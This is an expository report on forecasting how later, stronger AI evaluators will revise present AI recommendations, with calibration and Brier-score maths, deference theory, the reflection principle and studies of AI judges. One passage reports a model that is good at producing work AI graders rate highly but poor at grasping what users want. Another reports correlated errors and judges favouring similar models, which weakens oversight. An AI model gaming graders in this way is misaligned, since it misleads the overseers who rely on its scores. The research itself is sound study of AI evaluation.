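# Judging present AI reasoning by the verdicts of later, stronger systems

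## The proposal to let later systems judge earlier ones

A self-forecast is a reasoner's stated probability that a later, stronger evaluator will revise the reasoner's conclusion, or a prediction of how the evaluator will revise it. The reasoner can be a person, a committee or an AI system. Self-forecasts matter most for questions whose answers nobody can check at the time.

Suppose a charitable foundation has $50 million to spend on preparing for pandemics and asks a language model how to divide it. The model recommends putting most of the money into cleaner indoor air and little into vaccine stockpiles, and gives ten pages of reasons. The staff can check the arithmetic and the citations, but they have no way to check whether the strategy is good. There may be no pandemic in the next decade, and even if there is one, the foundation can't tell how things would have gone had it bought more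 vaccines.

One response is to wait for a better judge. An AI system of the 2030s, with more evidence and more skill, could read the same ten pages and assess the advice. This report calls such a system a later evaluator and its judgement a verdict, which may itself be wrong. A forecast of the verdict might help the foundation today, while the verdict itself is unavailable.

### Gooen's two versions

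Ozzie Gooen, who founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a forecasting nonprofit, suggested something like this in 2019. He imagined a prediction market or tournament, in which people bet on future events or submit probabilities for them. Most questions would stay open until shortly after someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can do. The idea was partly to save money, since writing exact rules for settling questions, and then settling them, is one of the main expenses of running such a contest. Gooen expected evaluation after AGI to be cheaper and possibly far more accurate. The organisers might promise to settle the questions only if AGI arrived within 30 years and passed some agreed threshold.

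Readers immediately doubted that anyone would collect a prize on those terms, or still want it. Gooen worried instead that an evaluator far more capable than its questioners might have values and concepts so different from theirs that they would find its answers arcane and useless. He gave a 2% chance that people would consider the idea useful in ten years.

The scheme differs from an ordinary long-range market in who settles the question, and so in what the organisers can ask. One reader could not see what it added, since any market still open when AGI arrives becomes a post-AGI market anyway. But the organisers of an ordinary market need a question that an event or a published statistic will settle. With a capable judge, they can also ask questions that no statistic answers. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, another of Gooen's posts, gives the example of how much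 a policy added to GDP between 2020 and 2030, compared with a world without it. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025) gives two more: which public companies would do best to fire their chief executives, and which systems of government most effectively drive economic development.

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a version with human judges. In *How To Fund Prestige Science* (2018), on the blog Overcoming Bias, each scientific paper has a small chance of being chosen by lottery some 30 years later. Historians then study the chosen papers and rank them against their contemporaries. In the meantime, traders bet on the ranking. *More Academic Prestige Futures*, on the same blog, lengthens the wait to a century or two. Historians have time for only a few papers, but traders don't know which ones will be chosen, so they have a reason to take every paper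 seriously. A lottery would likewise give forecasters a reason to be careful about thousands of AI recommendations, even if an expensive later evaluator judged only a few of them.

Gooen's 2025 essay lists ways to test AI systems that give strategic advice without waiting. Developers could have a system play strategy games such as Civilization 5, have it predict what particular experts would say after deliberation, or compare answers from models of different sizes. Most of these tests don't directly measure the quality of the advice, since a system that plays Civilization very well can still give poor advice on pandemic budgets. Comparing model sizes comes closer because the larger model stands in for the later evaluator, though two models that learned from the same text may well share a mistake. Sanjay, a reader of the essay, accepted that AI might come to answer strategic questions well,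 but added that "the tricky thing is how to test this."

Gooen's own answer, also from 2025, came in reply to someone who wanted strategy advice from a language model and some way to validate it. It has three steps:

1. An AI system (or a person) recommends a strategy today.
2. In ten years, the most trusted AI evaluator of the time scores that strategy on a numerical scale. Alternatively, everyone waits until some AI reaches a level they have agreed to trust.
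3. Back in the present, forecasters predict the score.

This no longer requires AGI, only an evaluator that people trust more than they trust today's systems. What should earn that trust is a separate question.

Something like the second step has already happened on a small scale. For *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, the AI researcher Karpathy (2025) collected the 930 articles on the daily front pages of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, from December 2015. He sent each article and its comment thread to ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking and asked it to work out what had since happened, name the most prescient and most wrong comments, and grade individual commenters. The run took about an hour and cost about $58, or six cents a discussion.

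Karpathy's test is better evidence that grading in hindsight is cheap than that it is accurate. He browsed the results for a few hours and found them very interesting, but he doesn't report checking the grades against a second judge. The task was also easy for its kind. One thread was about the troubles of the blood-testing company Theranos, and by 2025 the public record had settled who was right. There may never be such a clear record for the foundation's $50 million.

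The third step needs good forecasters, and AI systems have quickly become good at forecasting. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found them ahead of the human crowd but well behind a group of experts. A year later, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treated large trading profits as the sign that machines had overtaken the best human forecasters. One founder told the blog that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But events settle Kalshi's questions, so a trader there learns fairly soon whether a method works, while someone forecasting a verdict due in 2036 gets no such feedback before then.

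Gooen has also worked on a version that doesn't wait for later systems. The Foresight Institute's page *Ozzie Gooen* lists a 2026 project in which present-day language models evaluate strategy documents. In June 2026 Gooen announced that QURI was moving into maintenance mode.

In the three-step version, anyone can forecast the verdict. A forecast made by the system that gave the recommendation is a self-forecast. That system has one advantage over outsiders, since it may have some record of which steps in its argument were shaky. But any blind spot that caused a mistake in the recommendation is likely to affect the forecast too.

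### Predicting a better judge

One objection raised in discussion of the 2019 proposal was that forecasting the verdict means predicting what someone smarter than oneself would say. This objection applies to every version of the proposal. Gooen granted the point, asked whether anyone knew of literature on it, and said he was unsure how serious it was.

The objection is that a self-forecast looks either redundant or impossible. If the foundation's model could predict that a better evaluator would favour vaccines, and why, it would presumably recommend vaccines now. If it can't predict the reasons, it has no basis for a forecast.

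A forecast of the verdict does not have to contain the better answer, although the argument assumes that it does. A student who hands in a long proof may believe there is a 30% chance that the examiner will find an error, and suspect that any error is in the third lemma, because she wrote it at two in the morning. She does not know how to fix it, or she would have done so, but the examiner can still use her forecast to decide where to look first.

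A self-forecast can therefore make three different claims, and they differ a good deal in how much the forecaster has to know.

A whether-forecast gives the probability that the evaluator will revise the conclusion. The foundation's model might put it at 40% for its split of the money. A track record is enough to support such a number. If four in ten recommendations of this type have failed on review, 40% is a sensible starting estimate, even for a forecaster who has no idea what is wrong with this one. It is harder to define a revision. The evaluator might hold the same view with less confidence, or reverse it. It might also change the terms of the question, for instance by answering that "pandemic preparedness" combines problems that need separate budgets. Some small shift in confidence is close to certain, so a whether-forecast means little unless it specifies how large a change counts.

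A where-forecast predicts which part of the reasoning the evaluator will change. The model might predict that its estimate of how much clean air reduces transmission is the part most likely to change, and that its figures for the cost of vaccines will probably stay the same. Making this forecast requires some knowledge of the argument's structure, such as which premises rest on a single study and which the conclusion doesn't need. This may be the most useful forecast for the foundation, because its staff can spend next month working on the transmission estimate.

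A what-forecast states what the replacement will be. The objection is strongest here, though a forecaster can still assign probabilities. The model might give 60% to its own split, 25% to a plan that puts vaccines first, and 15% to anything else. It can do this without contradicting itself, since it still rates its own answer as the most likely. But "anything else" includes every plan that nobody has thought of yet, and the forecaster can't describe those plans even though it can assign a probability to the whole category.

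A forecaster that is right about one of these claims may still be wrong about the others. It could correctly predict how many of its conclusions later systems will reject without knowing which premises will lead to those rejections.

All three are claims about a judgement that is itself an estimate. In *Higher-Order Forecasts*, Gooen (2024) calls the facts zeroth-order, an ordinary forecast about the facts first-order, and a forecast about a first-order forecast second-order. A self-forecast is second-order when the verdict is only a better-informed estimate. Gooen points out that poor lower-order forecasts limit the value of higher-order ones.

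A related proposal shows how much Gooen's three steps depend on the evaluator. *Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes having a model predict its own next prediction. In August, for example, the model predicts its September prediction of its October forecast for a November election. Its developers reward each answer for matching the next one, and the last answer for matching the election result. Arun notes that without the result, the model could give any answer as long as its later answers agreed. Gooen's steps use the evaluator's verdict where Arun uses the election result, so the forecasts are never checked against anything outside the evaluator.

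### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. If a system assigns a 20% chance to the evaluator revising a recommendation, its credence in revision is 0.2.

A single outcome cannot show whether a credence of 0.2 was right, so credences have to be tested over many cases. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A system that gives each of ten recommendations a 0.2 probability of being revised is well calibrated on them if the evaluator later revises two.

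Lu used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. In the example, each of the two revised recommendations scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and each of the eight others scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, so the average is 0.16.

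Other self-forecasts about the same ten recommendations would have scored as follows:

| Stated probability of revision | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 for all ten | 0.25 |
| 0.01 for all ten | 0.196 |
| 0.2 for all ten | 0.16 |
| 0.5 for four, among them the two that the evaluator revises; 0 for the other six | 0.10 |

The second row shows an overconfident system. Giving 0.01 instead of 0.2 lowers its penalty by about 0.04 on each of the eight recommendations that survive, but raises it by 0.34 on each of the two that do not, because squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately.

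The last two rows are both perfectly calibrated. In one, every recommendation is marked 0.2, which is the overall rate of revision. In the last, four recommendations are marked 0.5 and six are marked 0, and the evaluator revises two of the four and none of the six. The last row scores much better because its forecasts help identify which recommendations will be revised. Since a system can be calibrated just by forecasting the overall rate every time, it is more informative to compare its score with that of a forecaster who knows only that rate.

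The score also rewards honest reporting. If a system's real credence in revision is *p* and it reports *q*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on *q*, and the first is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so reporting any other number makes the expected score worse.

The same arithmetic works for where-forecasts, with a separate probability for each premise, and for what-forecasts, with one for each rival answer. The outcome in the formula is always the evaluator's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. If a later evaluator wrongly rejects a sound recommendation, a system that gave revision a probability of 0.9 scores an excellent 0.01, while a system that gave it 0.1 scores 0.81.

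## When a later verdict deserves more trust

If the evaluator of the 2030s wrongly rejects the foundation's plan, the foundation gets worse advice than it already had. So the foundation needs a reason to expect the verdict to be better than the recommendation. Neither the evaluator's later date nor its greater general ability is enough by itself.

A later evaluator can be the better judge in four ways. It may have more evidence, such as ten more years of trials of air filters in schools. It may do more computation with the same evidence, such as simulating a thousand outbreaks when the original model worked through two. It may make fewer reasoning errors, and so detect that the original model counted one benefit twice. Or it may have better concepts. Doctors who blamed malaria on bad air lacked the idea of a parasite carried by insects. More records of swamps and fevers would have kept supporting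 their theory, since mosquitoes breed in swamps.

An evaluator can have one of these advantages without the others. When ChatGPT 5.1 graded decade-old Hacker News comments for Karpathy, its advantage was mostly evidence. It had information about how the Theranos story ended that a commenter in 2015 lacked, but the commenter may have reasoned just as well.

A later date doesn't guarantee any of the four for a particular question. If no pandemic comes, the evaluator of 2036 may have little more evidence about which plan was better. It may even have less, if the foundation's staff heard something from a vaccine manufacturer in 2026 and never wrote it down. Whoever runs the evaluator may also spend as little as Karpathy did, which was six cents per discussion.

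General ability is a better guide than the date, but still a rough one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. By this account, it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, but it has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but an evaluator like that could find every slip in the foundation's ten pages and still answer the wrong question.

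### A brilliant but biased evaluator

Suppose the 2036 evaluator reasons superbly but favours engineering solutions because its developer trained it on engineers' ratings. It endorses the plan for cleaner air. How much the foundation learns from this depends on how often the evaluator endorses bad engineering plans. If it endorses 95% of good ones and 90% of bad ones, its endorsement multiplies the odds that the plan is good by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A rejection would be more informative. It would double the odds that the plan is bad, because the evaluator rejects 10% of bad plans and 5% of good ones.

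This calculation treats the verdict as evidence of whether the plan was good. Another view is that the verdict itself makes the conclusion true, roughly as a referee's decision makes something a goal. On that view, the evaluator can't be biased, because there is no independent fact for it to misjudge.

People sometimes attribute such a view to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described the truth in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One of his examples was the speed of light. Some scientists measure it by observing the moons of Jupiter, and others use apparatus on Earth. Their results differ at first but converge as they perfect their methods.

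For Peirce, though, inquiry has no end date and no final judge. He accepted that human perversity might lead everyone to believe an arbitrary proposition for as long as the species existed, but this would still not be the belief that investigation would produce if carried far enough. So Peirce could also call the 2036 evaluator wrong, provided that further inquiry would correct its preference for engineering. The foundation should therefore treat a verdict reached at any particular date the same way under his view as under the evidence view.

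The two views disagree about questions that no amount of inquiry would settle. Suppose a pandemic arrives in 2031, and someone asks how many lives the foundation would have saved by buying vaccines instead. On the evidence view, there may be a right answer that nobody will ever find. Peirce thought it unphilosophical to assume that investigation could never answer a given question, but that is a hope about inquiry, and a critic can reasonably ask whether there is still a true answer if investigation never finds one.

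The idea that a verdict constitutes the truth is most plausible for questions of value, such as how to weigh the death of a child against that of an 80-year-old. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that moral facts are facts about what people would value under idealised conditions. If so, a judgement that people reached under those conditions would constitute the moral truth, not just be evidence of it. But those people would be human beings, and a later AI system could only estimate what they would think after ideal reflection.

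Even a biased verdict determines whether a forecast of it was correct. Forecasters therefore have a reason to study the evaluator's biases, and an AI may predict the verdict on its own reasoning well largely because it knows them.

### Deferring to an adviser

The simplest way to defer to someone is to adopt their credence as one's own. If *H* is the claim that the clean-air plan is the better one, a foundation that fully defers to an adviser satisfies

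P(*H*, given that the adviser's credence in *H* is *x*) = *x*.

Learning that the adviser's credence is 0.8 then moves the foundation's credence to 0.8, whatever it was before.

The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), deals with the case where this goes wrong because the person taking advice has some extra evidence. Say the foundation's staff know that the main manufacturer of air filters can't fill new orders until 2031, and the evaluator doesn't. Its 0.8 ignores the delay. Elga's remedy is to defer to the adviser's judgement about how evidence bears on the question, and to supply the missing evidence. Writing *A* for the adviser's credences and *E* for the extra evidence, the rule becomes

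P(*H*, given *E* and the adviser's credences *A*) = *A*(*H* given *E*).

If the evaluator would have lowered its credence to 0.3 on hearing about the delay, the foundation's credence should be 0.3. Elga calls an adviser treated this way a guru. The rule suits a later evaluator well because it may have ten years of new evidence but lack some of the old evidence.

Knowing more and reasoning better are separate grounds for deference. Ned Hall, another philosopher, distinguished them in *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004) as the database-expert, who has more information, and the analyst-expert, who is better at judging how one proposition bears on another. From an evaluator that is only a database-expert, the foundation should want the data. It can ask what happened in the school trials and redo the reasoning itself. Only an evaluator that is also the better analyst gives the foundation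 a reason to adopt a conclusion whose argument it can't follow. The brilliant but biased evaluator fits neither description neatly. Its information is good, and its analysis is good except where the answer touches on engineering. (The exact conditions under which deference is coherent belong to probability theory, and the next section takes them up.)

Elga also argues that when an adviser disagrees with someone, that person's confidence in being right should equal what they would have expected before thinking the disputed question through. If the foundation would have expected the evaluator to be right in 70% of their disagreements, it should still put the chance at 70% after the evaluator rejects its plan. It can't trust the evaluator less just because the evaluator disagreed.

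The difficulty is finding the 70% figure. Elga grants that there may be no such figure for a dispute like the one over abortion, because the two sides also disagree about many connected questions, so neither has a neutral record by which to rate the other. Pandemic strategy is less entangled with other disagreements. But someone who distrusts the evaluator about air filters may well distrust it about lockdowns and drug trials too, which would leave few agreed answers by which to rate it.

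### How well present models judge

Researchers have begun to measure whether capable models are good judges of work that has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final set has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

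Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time and the worst about 41%, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about ten points, so nearly all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models of the time at general agentic tasks. Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum. No other model improved with more reasoning effort in both of the formats that Baig and colleagues tried.

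Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 already agreed with the labels 69% of the time on the 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different questions.

Low scores could mean that the models are bad judges or that the labels are doubtful. The labels needed heavy filtering. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49% afterwards. It reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence. The labels also record which proposal a researcher preferred, not how the project would have turned out. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because each had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models worked alone.

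Independent mistakes in the labels would explain little of the models' poor performance. Suppose each researcher picks the truly better proposal with probability *a*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which is 0.77 when *a* is about 0.87. A perfect judge would match the labels 87% of the time. A judge that matched them 60% of the time would pick the better proposal in about 64% of cases, which is still poor.

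All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they could share the same mistakes. If they had all picked up the same wrong idea of what a good proposal looks like, they would agree with one another, and a sound judge would score badly for disagreeing with them.

When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, some models changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. This makes those models unreliable judges, whether or not the labels are correct. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though this comparison used only 18 pairs. So the models do judge badly, but it remains unclear how badly.

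Baig and colleagues also classified the reasons that came up when researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A careful, well-read evaluator would avoid both. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and ten more years of evidence might settle many of those. But in 21% the researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Even an evaluator with more care, knowledge and evidence might have no better claim to decide what those weights should be.

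Models do much better when they are scored by the results of experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, so this doesn't contradict the results from TASTE. The models in *TasteVal* could also correct themselves after each experiment, while a judge in TASTE only reads two proposals and chooses one. An evaluator of the foundation's plan would be in roughly the same position as the TASTE judge, at least if no pandemic had happened in the meantime.

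An evaluator in the 2030s would also face the difficulty of judging work by systems much older than the ones it was used to. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a small version of this problem in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*. They collected answers to difficult mathematics problems from a group of weaker, mostly older models and a group of stronger, mostly newer ones. They then trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs in which only one was correct. Some judges trained only on the weaker models' answers and some only on the stronger models'.

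Every judge trained on weaker answers did worse when it moved to stronger ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Moving from stronger answers to weaker ones, the direction that matters for the foundation, was easier. On the weaker answers, judges trained on stronger ones came within 3.3 points of judges trained on weaker ones, and sometimes beat them. Singh and colleagues found much the same pattern in a later version of the paper, which added multiple-choice questions from law, history and other fields.

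This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants later systems to read old recommendations. But Singh and colleagues varied the answers a judge trained on, not the judge's strength, and every question had a known answer. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions that were not in their training, by as much as ten points. This is the study's least encouraging result, but it may be the more relevant one because the foundation's question will probably be new to its evaluator.

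### When models share mistakes

If the foundation's model recommends clean air in 2026 and its successor agrees in 2036, the strength of that confirmation depends on whether the successor would also have agreed with a mistaken recommendation.

Suppose the foundation starts with a credence of 0.6 that the recommendation is right, and the successor endorses right recommendations 90% of the time. If the successor's mistakes are largely its own, it might endorse wrong ones 20% of the time. If it learned from the same text as its predecessor and has many of the same blind spots, it might endorse 60% of them. Bayes' theorem then gives these credences:

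| The successor endorses wrong recommendations | Credence after it agrees | Credence after it disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the time | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 60% of the time | 0.69 | 0.27 |

Shared blind spots take away most of the value of a successor's agreement as evidence, but less of the value of its disagreement. In the second row, the successor rejects the recommendation even though it was inclined to make the same mistakes, and the foundation's credence still falls by more than half.

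There is good evidence that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, chance would produce about 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results, and also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own.

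These studies used questions with known answers and models that are now old. Still, if models make more similar errors as they become more accurate, the successor may judge more accurately than its predecessor but provide a less independent check than its accuracy suggests.

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, rated critiques of arguments in philosophy and AI strategy. Among critiques that a human expert considered nearly worthless, it gave top marks to 29% of those written by AI systems and 10% of those written by people. Fluent machine prose may have raised its ratings. But other AI judges had helped select the AI-written critiques for the dataset, so an AI judge may have been unusually likely to overrate them. After training on expert ratings, the model gave top marks to none of the worthless critiques, and it kept most of its improvement when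 the critiques were reworded. The fault was therefore correctable, at least where experts could provide ratings.

Shared mistakes can inflate the scores of self-forecasts. A model that gives a 5% chance of revision to a conclusion with a hidden flaw will score very well if its successor misses the flaw too. Scores would be highest for the pairs of systems with the most blind spots in common, whose agreement is the weakest evidence that a conclusion is right.

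### Borrowing trust from checkable questions

One way to choose an evaluator for uncheckable questions is to test the candidates on checkable ones. Bentham's Bulldog credits a detailed version of this plan to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or general approach to forming beliefs. One might give intuitions a lot of weight, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well. The developers find out which constitution does best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They then ask the system with that constitution the uncheckable questions and trust its answers.

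Under this approach, the foundation would choose its evaluator by track record. A system that had done well for years on questions about infection rates and vaccine trials would judge the $50 million plan.

Bentham's Bulldog also raises the main objection, that checkable questions and ethical ones may need different reasoning. Success on checkable questions might come mostly from finding simple theories that fit plenty of data, while success in ethics might depend on starting from the right intuitions. A system with the wrong intuitions could reason from them perfectly and still be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog replies that no other plan seems to come closer, and that it is hard to see what could give people assurance if this one fails. He puts the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions.

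The reply is too pessimistic, because people can adjust for the differences between the two kinds of question. They can consider whether a system's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves, as well as whether they have worked elsewhere. They can also test the system on some questions whose answers nobody can check but almost everyone accepts, such as whether pointless agony is bad.

A harder problem is that results on checkable questions may not distinguish one constitution from another. Two constitutions could produce equally good results in physics and forecasting but differ completely in how much weight they give to people who will live in 500 years, and the plan would offer no way to choose between them. The plan works best when an uncheckable question is made up of checkable parts. Much of the pandemic question is, since it depends on transmission rates, prices and delivery times,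 but how to weigh present deaths against future ones is not.

The TASTE results loosely fit the objection. Models that led on tasks with checkable outcomes were no better than chance at matching researchers' preferences between proposals. Someone choosing a judge of proposals by its general record in August 2026 could easily have picked one of these models. But the preference labels may be wrong, in which case the results are weaker evidence about whether skill carries over from checkable tasks to judging proposals.

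Bentham's Bulldog describes a second plan, an "escalating ladder". Philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they like the conclusions. Developers use the grades to produce systems somewhat better at philosophy than the philosophers, and each generation then grades the next. The plan requires each generation to recognise better philosophy than it can produce. People can do something similar when they admire a proof they could not have found, but it is less clear that every generation could do this in philosophy. Singh and colleagues' judges did worse on answers from stronger models, which is a small piece of evidence against relying on it.

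For both plans, Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for convergence. If systems with very different methods reach the same answer, that is some evidence that they are tracking the truth, and people could trust the systems on those questions but not on the rest. As the table of credences above shows, the strength of this evidence depends on how independent the systems are. Systems with different constitutions may still agree because they all learned the same views from the same human writing. Measurements of the speed of light were more plausibly independent, since a flaw in a laboratory instrument would not affect an estimate based on the moons of Jupiter.

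## Why a coherent reasoner cannot predict which way it will be revised

Suppose the foundation's model has a credence of 0.7 that the clean-air plan is better, and expects the 2036 evaluator's credence to be about 0.6. If the model trusts the evaluator, it has made a mistake. A better judge's lower confidence is a reason to be less confident, and the model already expects that lower confidence, so it should lower its credence to about 0.6 now.

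A short argument from probability theory shows that a coherent model cannot predict which way a later evaluator will revise its judgment. The model can still forecast how large the revision will be and how likely the evaluator is to reverse the conclusion. The argument works only if the evaluator deserves a particular kind of trust, which it may not.

### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should treat their own later selves as experts. His reflection principle is the rule for full deference to an adviser, with one's later self as the adviser:

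P(*H*, given that one's later credence in *H* is *x*) = *x*,

where P stands for one's present credences. A reasoner can apply the same rule to any later evaluator that it fully trusts.

The reasoner doesn't know where the evaluator's credence will end up, but it can give each possibility a probability. By the law of total probability, its credence in *H* is the average of its credences under each possibility, weighted by how likely each one is:

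P(*H*) = Σ P(the evaluator ends at *x*) × P(*H*, given that the evaluator ends at *x*)

= Σ P(the evaluator ends at *x*) × *x*

= the expected value of the evaluator's credence.

The second line uses the reflection principle to replace the last factor with *x*, and the third is the definition of an expected value. The result is the martingale property: a reasoner's present credence equals the average of the credences it expects the evaluator to reach. (This covers only evaluators that end up with some credence in *H*, not one that replaces *H* with an idea nobody has had yet.)

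If a model fully trusts a later evaluator, its credence in a claim should equal the average credence it expects the evaluator to have. A model that assigns the claim 0.7 but expects the evaluator to average 0.6 violates this condition. It can lower its credence, change its forecast, or report that it doesn't fully trust the evaluator.

Van Fraassen defended the reflection principle with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives the general recipe. Say a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that her credence in *H* will be 0.6 next year. If she learned that it would be, she would still have a credence of 0.7 today. A bookmaker can then offer her these bets:

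- For 70 cents she buys a ticket that pays $1 if *H* is true. She gets a refund if her credence next year is anything other than 0.6.
- She bets 5 cents at even odds that her credence next year will be 0.6.
- If it is 0.6, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 60 cents, which she will then consider a fair price.

She loses 5 cents either way. If her credence becomes 0.6, she loses 10 cents on the ticket and wins 5 on the side bet. If it doesn't, she gets her refund and loses 5 cents on the side bet.

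The bookmaker's trick works only if she trades at her own later credence. She doesn't have to trade at another system's credences, so the bookmaker can't exploit her for disagreeing with a later evaluator. When the evaluator is another system, the argument for reflection depends entirely on how far she trusts that evaluator.

An early objection to the whole proposal was that a self-forecast is either redundant or impossible. The objection is correct for net changes of credence. If a reasoner predicts that a trusted evaluator will be less confident on average, it should lower its own credence to match, and then it has no net change left to predict.

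### What is left to forecast

Suppose the model's current probability is 0.7, and it assigns probability 2/3 to the evaluator moving to 0.9 and 1/3 to the evaluator moving to 0.3. The average is (2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.3) = 0.7, so the forecast has the martingale property. But the model also assigns a one-in-three chance to a verdict against the plan.

A coherent reasoner can know which direction of revision is more likely, but its expected change must be zero. If the evaluator is twice as likely to raise the model's credence as to lower it, but a fall would be twice as large as a rise, the two cancel. Similarly, someone who is 99% sure of a fact that tomorrow's newspaper will settle should think it likely that they will be slightly more confident tomorrow.

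Very different forecasts are compatible with a credence of 0.7:

| Where the evaluator may end up | Chance that it ends at 0.5 or lower | Expected squared movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 or 0.65, equally likely | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 (probability 2/3) or 0.3 (1/3) | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 1 (probability 0.4) or 0.5 (0.6) | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 1 (probability 0.7) or 0 (0.3) | 0.3 | 0.21 |

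Squared movement is the square of the change in credence, so a move from 0.7 to 0.9 counts as 0.04. The top row describes an evaluator that will learn nothing relevant, and the bottom row describes one that will learn the truth. To choose between the rows, the model has to judge how much the evaluator will learn. That judgment depends on facts about pandemics and future research, which the model can't derive from the martingale property.

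The 0.6 in the fourth row is the highest possible value in that column. Whenever a trusted evaluator ends at 0.5 or lower, the chance that *H* is false is at least one half. The total chance that *H* is false is only 0.3, so the evaluator can end there at most 60% of the time. In general, a reasoner with credence *p* can assign a probability of at most 2(1 − *p*) to such a reversal. At a credence of 0.95, the maximum is 10%.

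This lets us catch some bad self-forecasts without waiting for the evaluator. If a system is 95% sure of its recommendation and also gives a 30% chance that a trusted evaluator will reverse it, at least one of those numbers is wrong. A forecast of revision also limits how confident a system can coherently be now. The foundation's model put the chance of revision at 40%, based on a track record, so its credence in its plan should have been at most 0.8, assuming that "revision" means a fall to 0.5 or lower.

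### How much movement to expect

In the example, the expected squared movement of 0.08 equals the expected fall in uncertainty from the model's credence to the evaluator's. A common measure of the uncertainty in a credence *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 at certainty and highest, at 0.25, when *p* = 0.5. The model starts with an uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The evaluator's uncertainty will be 0.09 if it moves to 0.9 and 0.21 if it moves to 0.3. Weighted by the model's probabilities for those two moves, the average is 0.13, which is 0.08 below the starting value.

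The two quantities are equal only on average. If the evaluator moves to 0.9, the squared movement is 0.04 and uncertainty falls by 0.12. If it moves to 0.3, the squared movement is 0.16 and uncertainty doesn't fall.

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that this equality holds for every sequence of credences with the martingale property, whatever the evidence and however many steps there are. The proof is short. For a move from *p* to *q*, squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

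(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The reasoner knows *p* beforehand, so 2*p* − 1 is a fixed number, and by the martingale property the expected value of *p* − *q* is zero. The expected difference is therefore zero at each step, and so is the expected sum of the differences over many steps.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. Her credence starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, for a total squared movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4.

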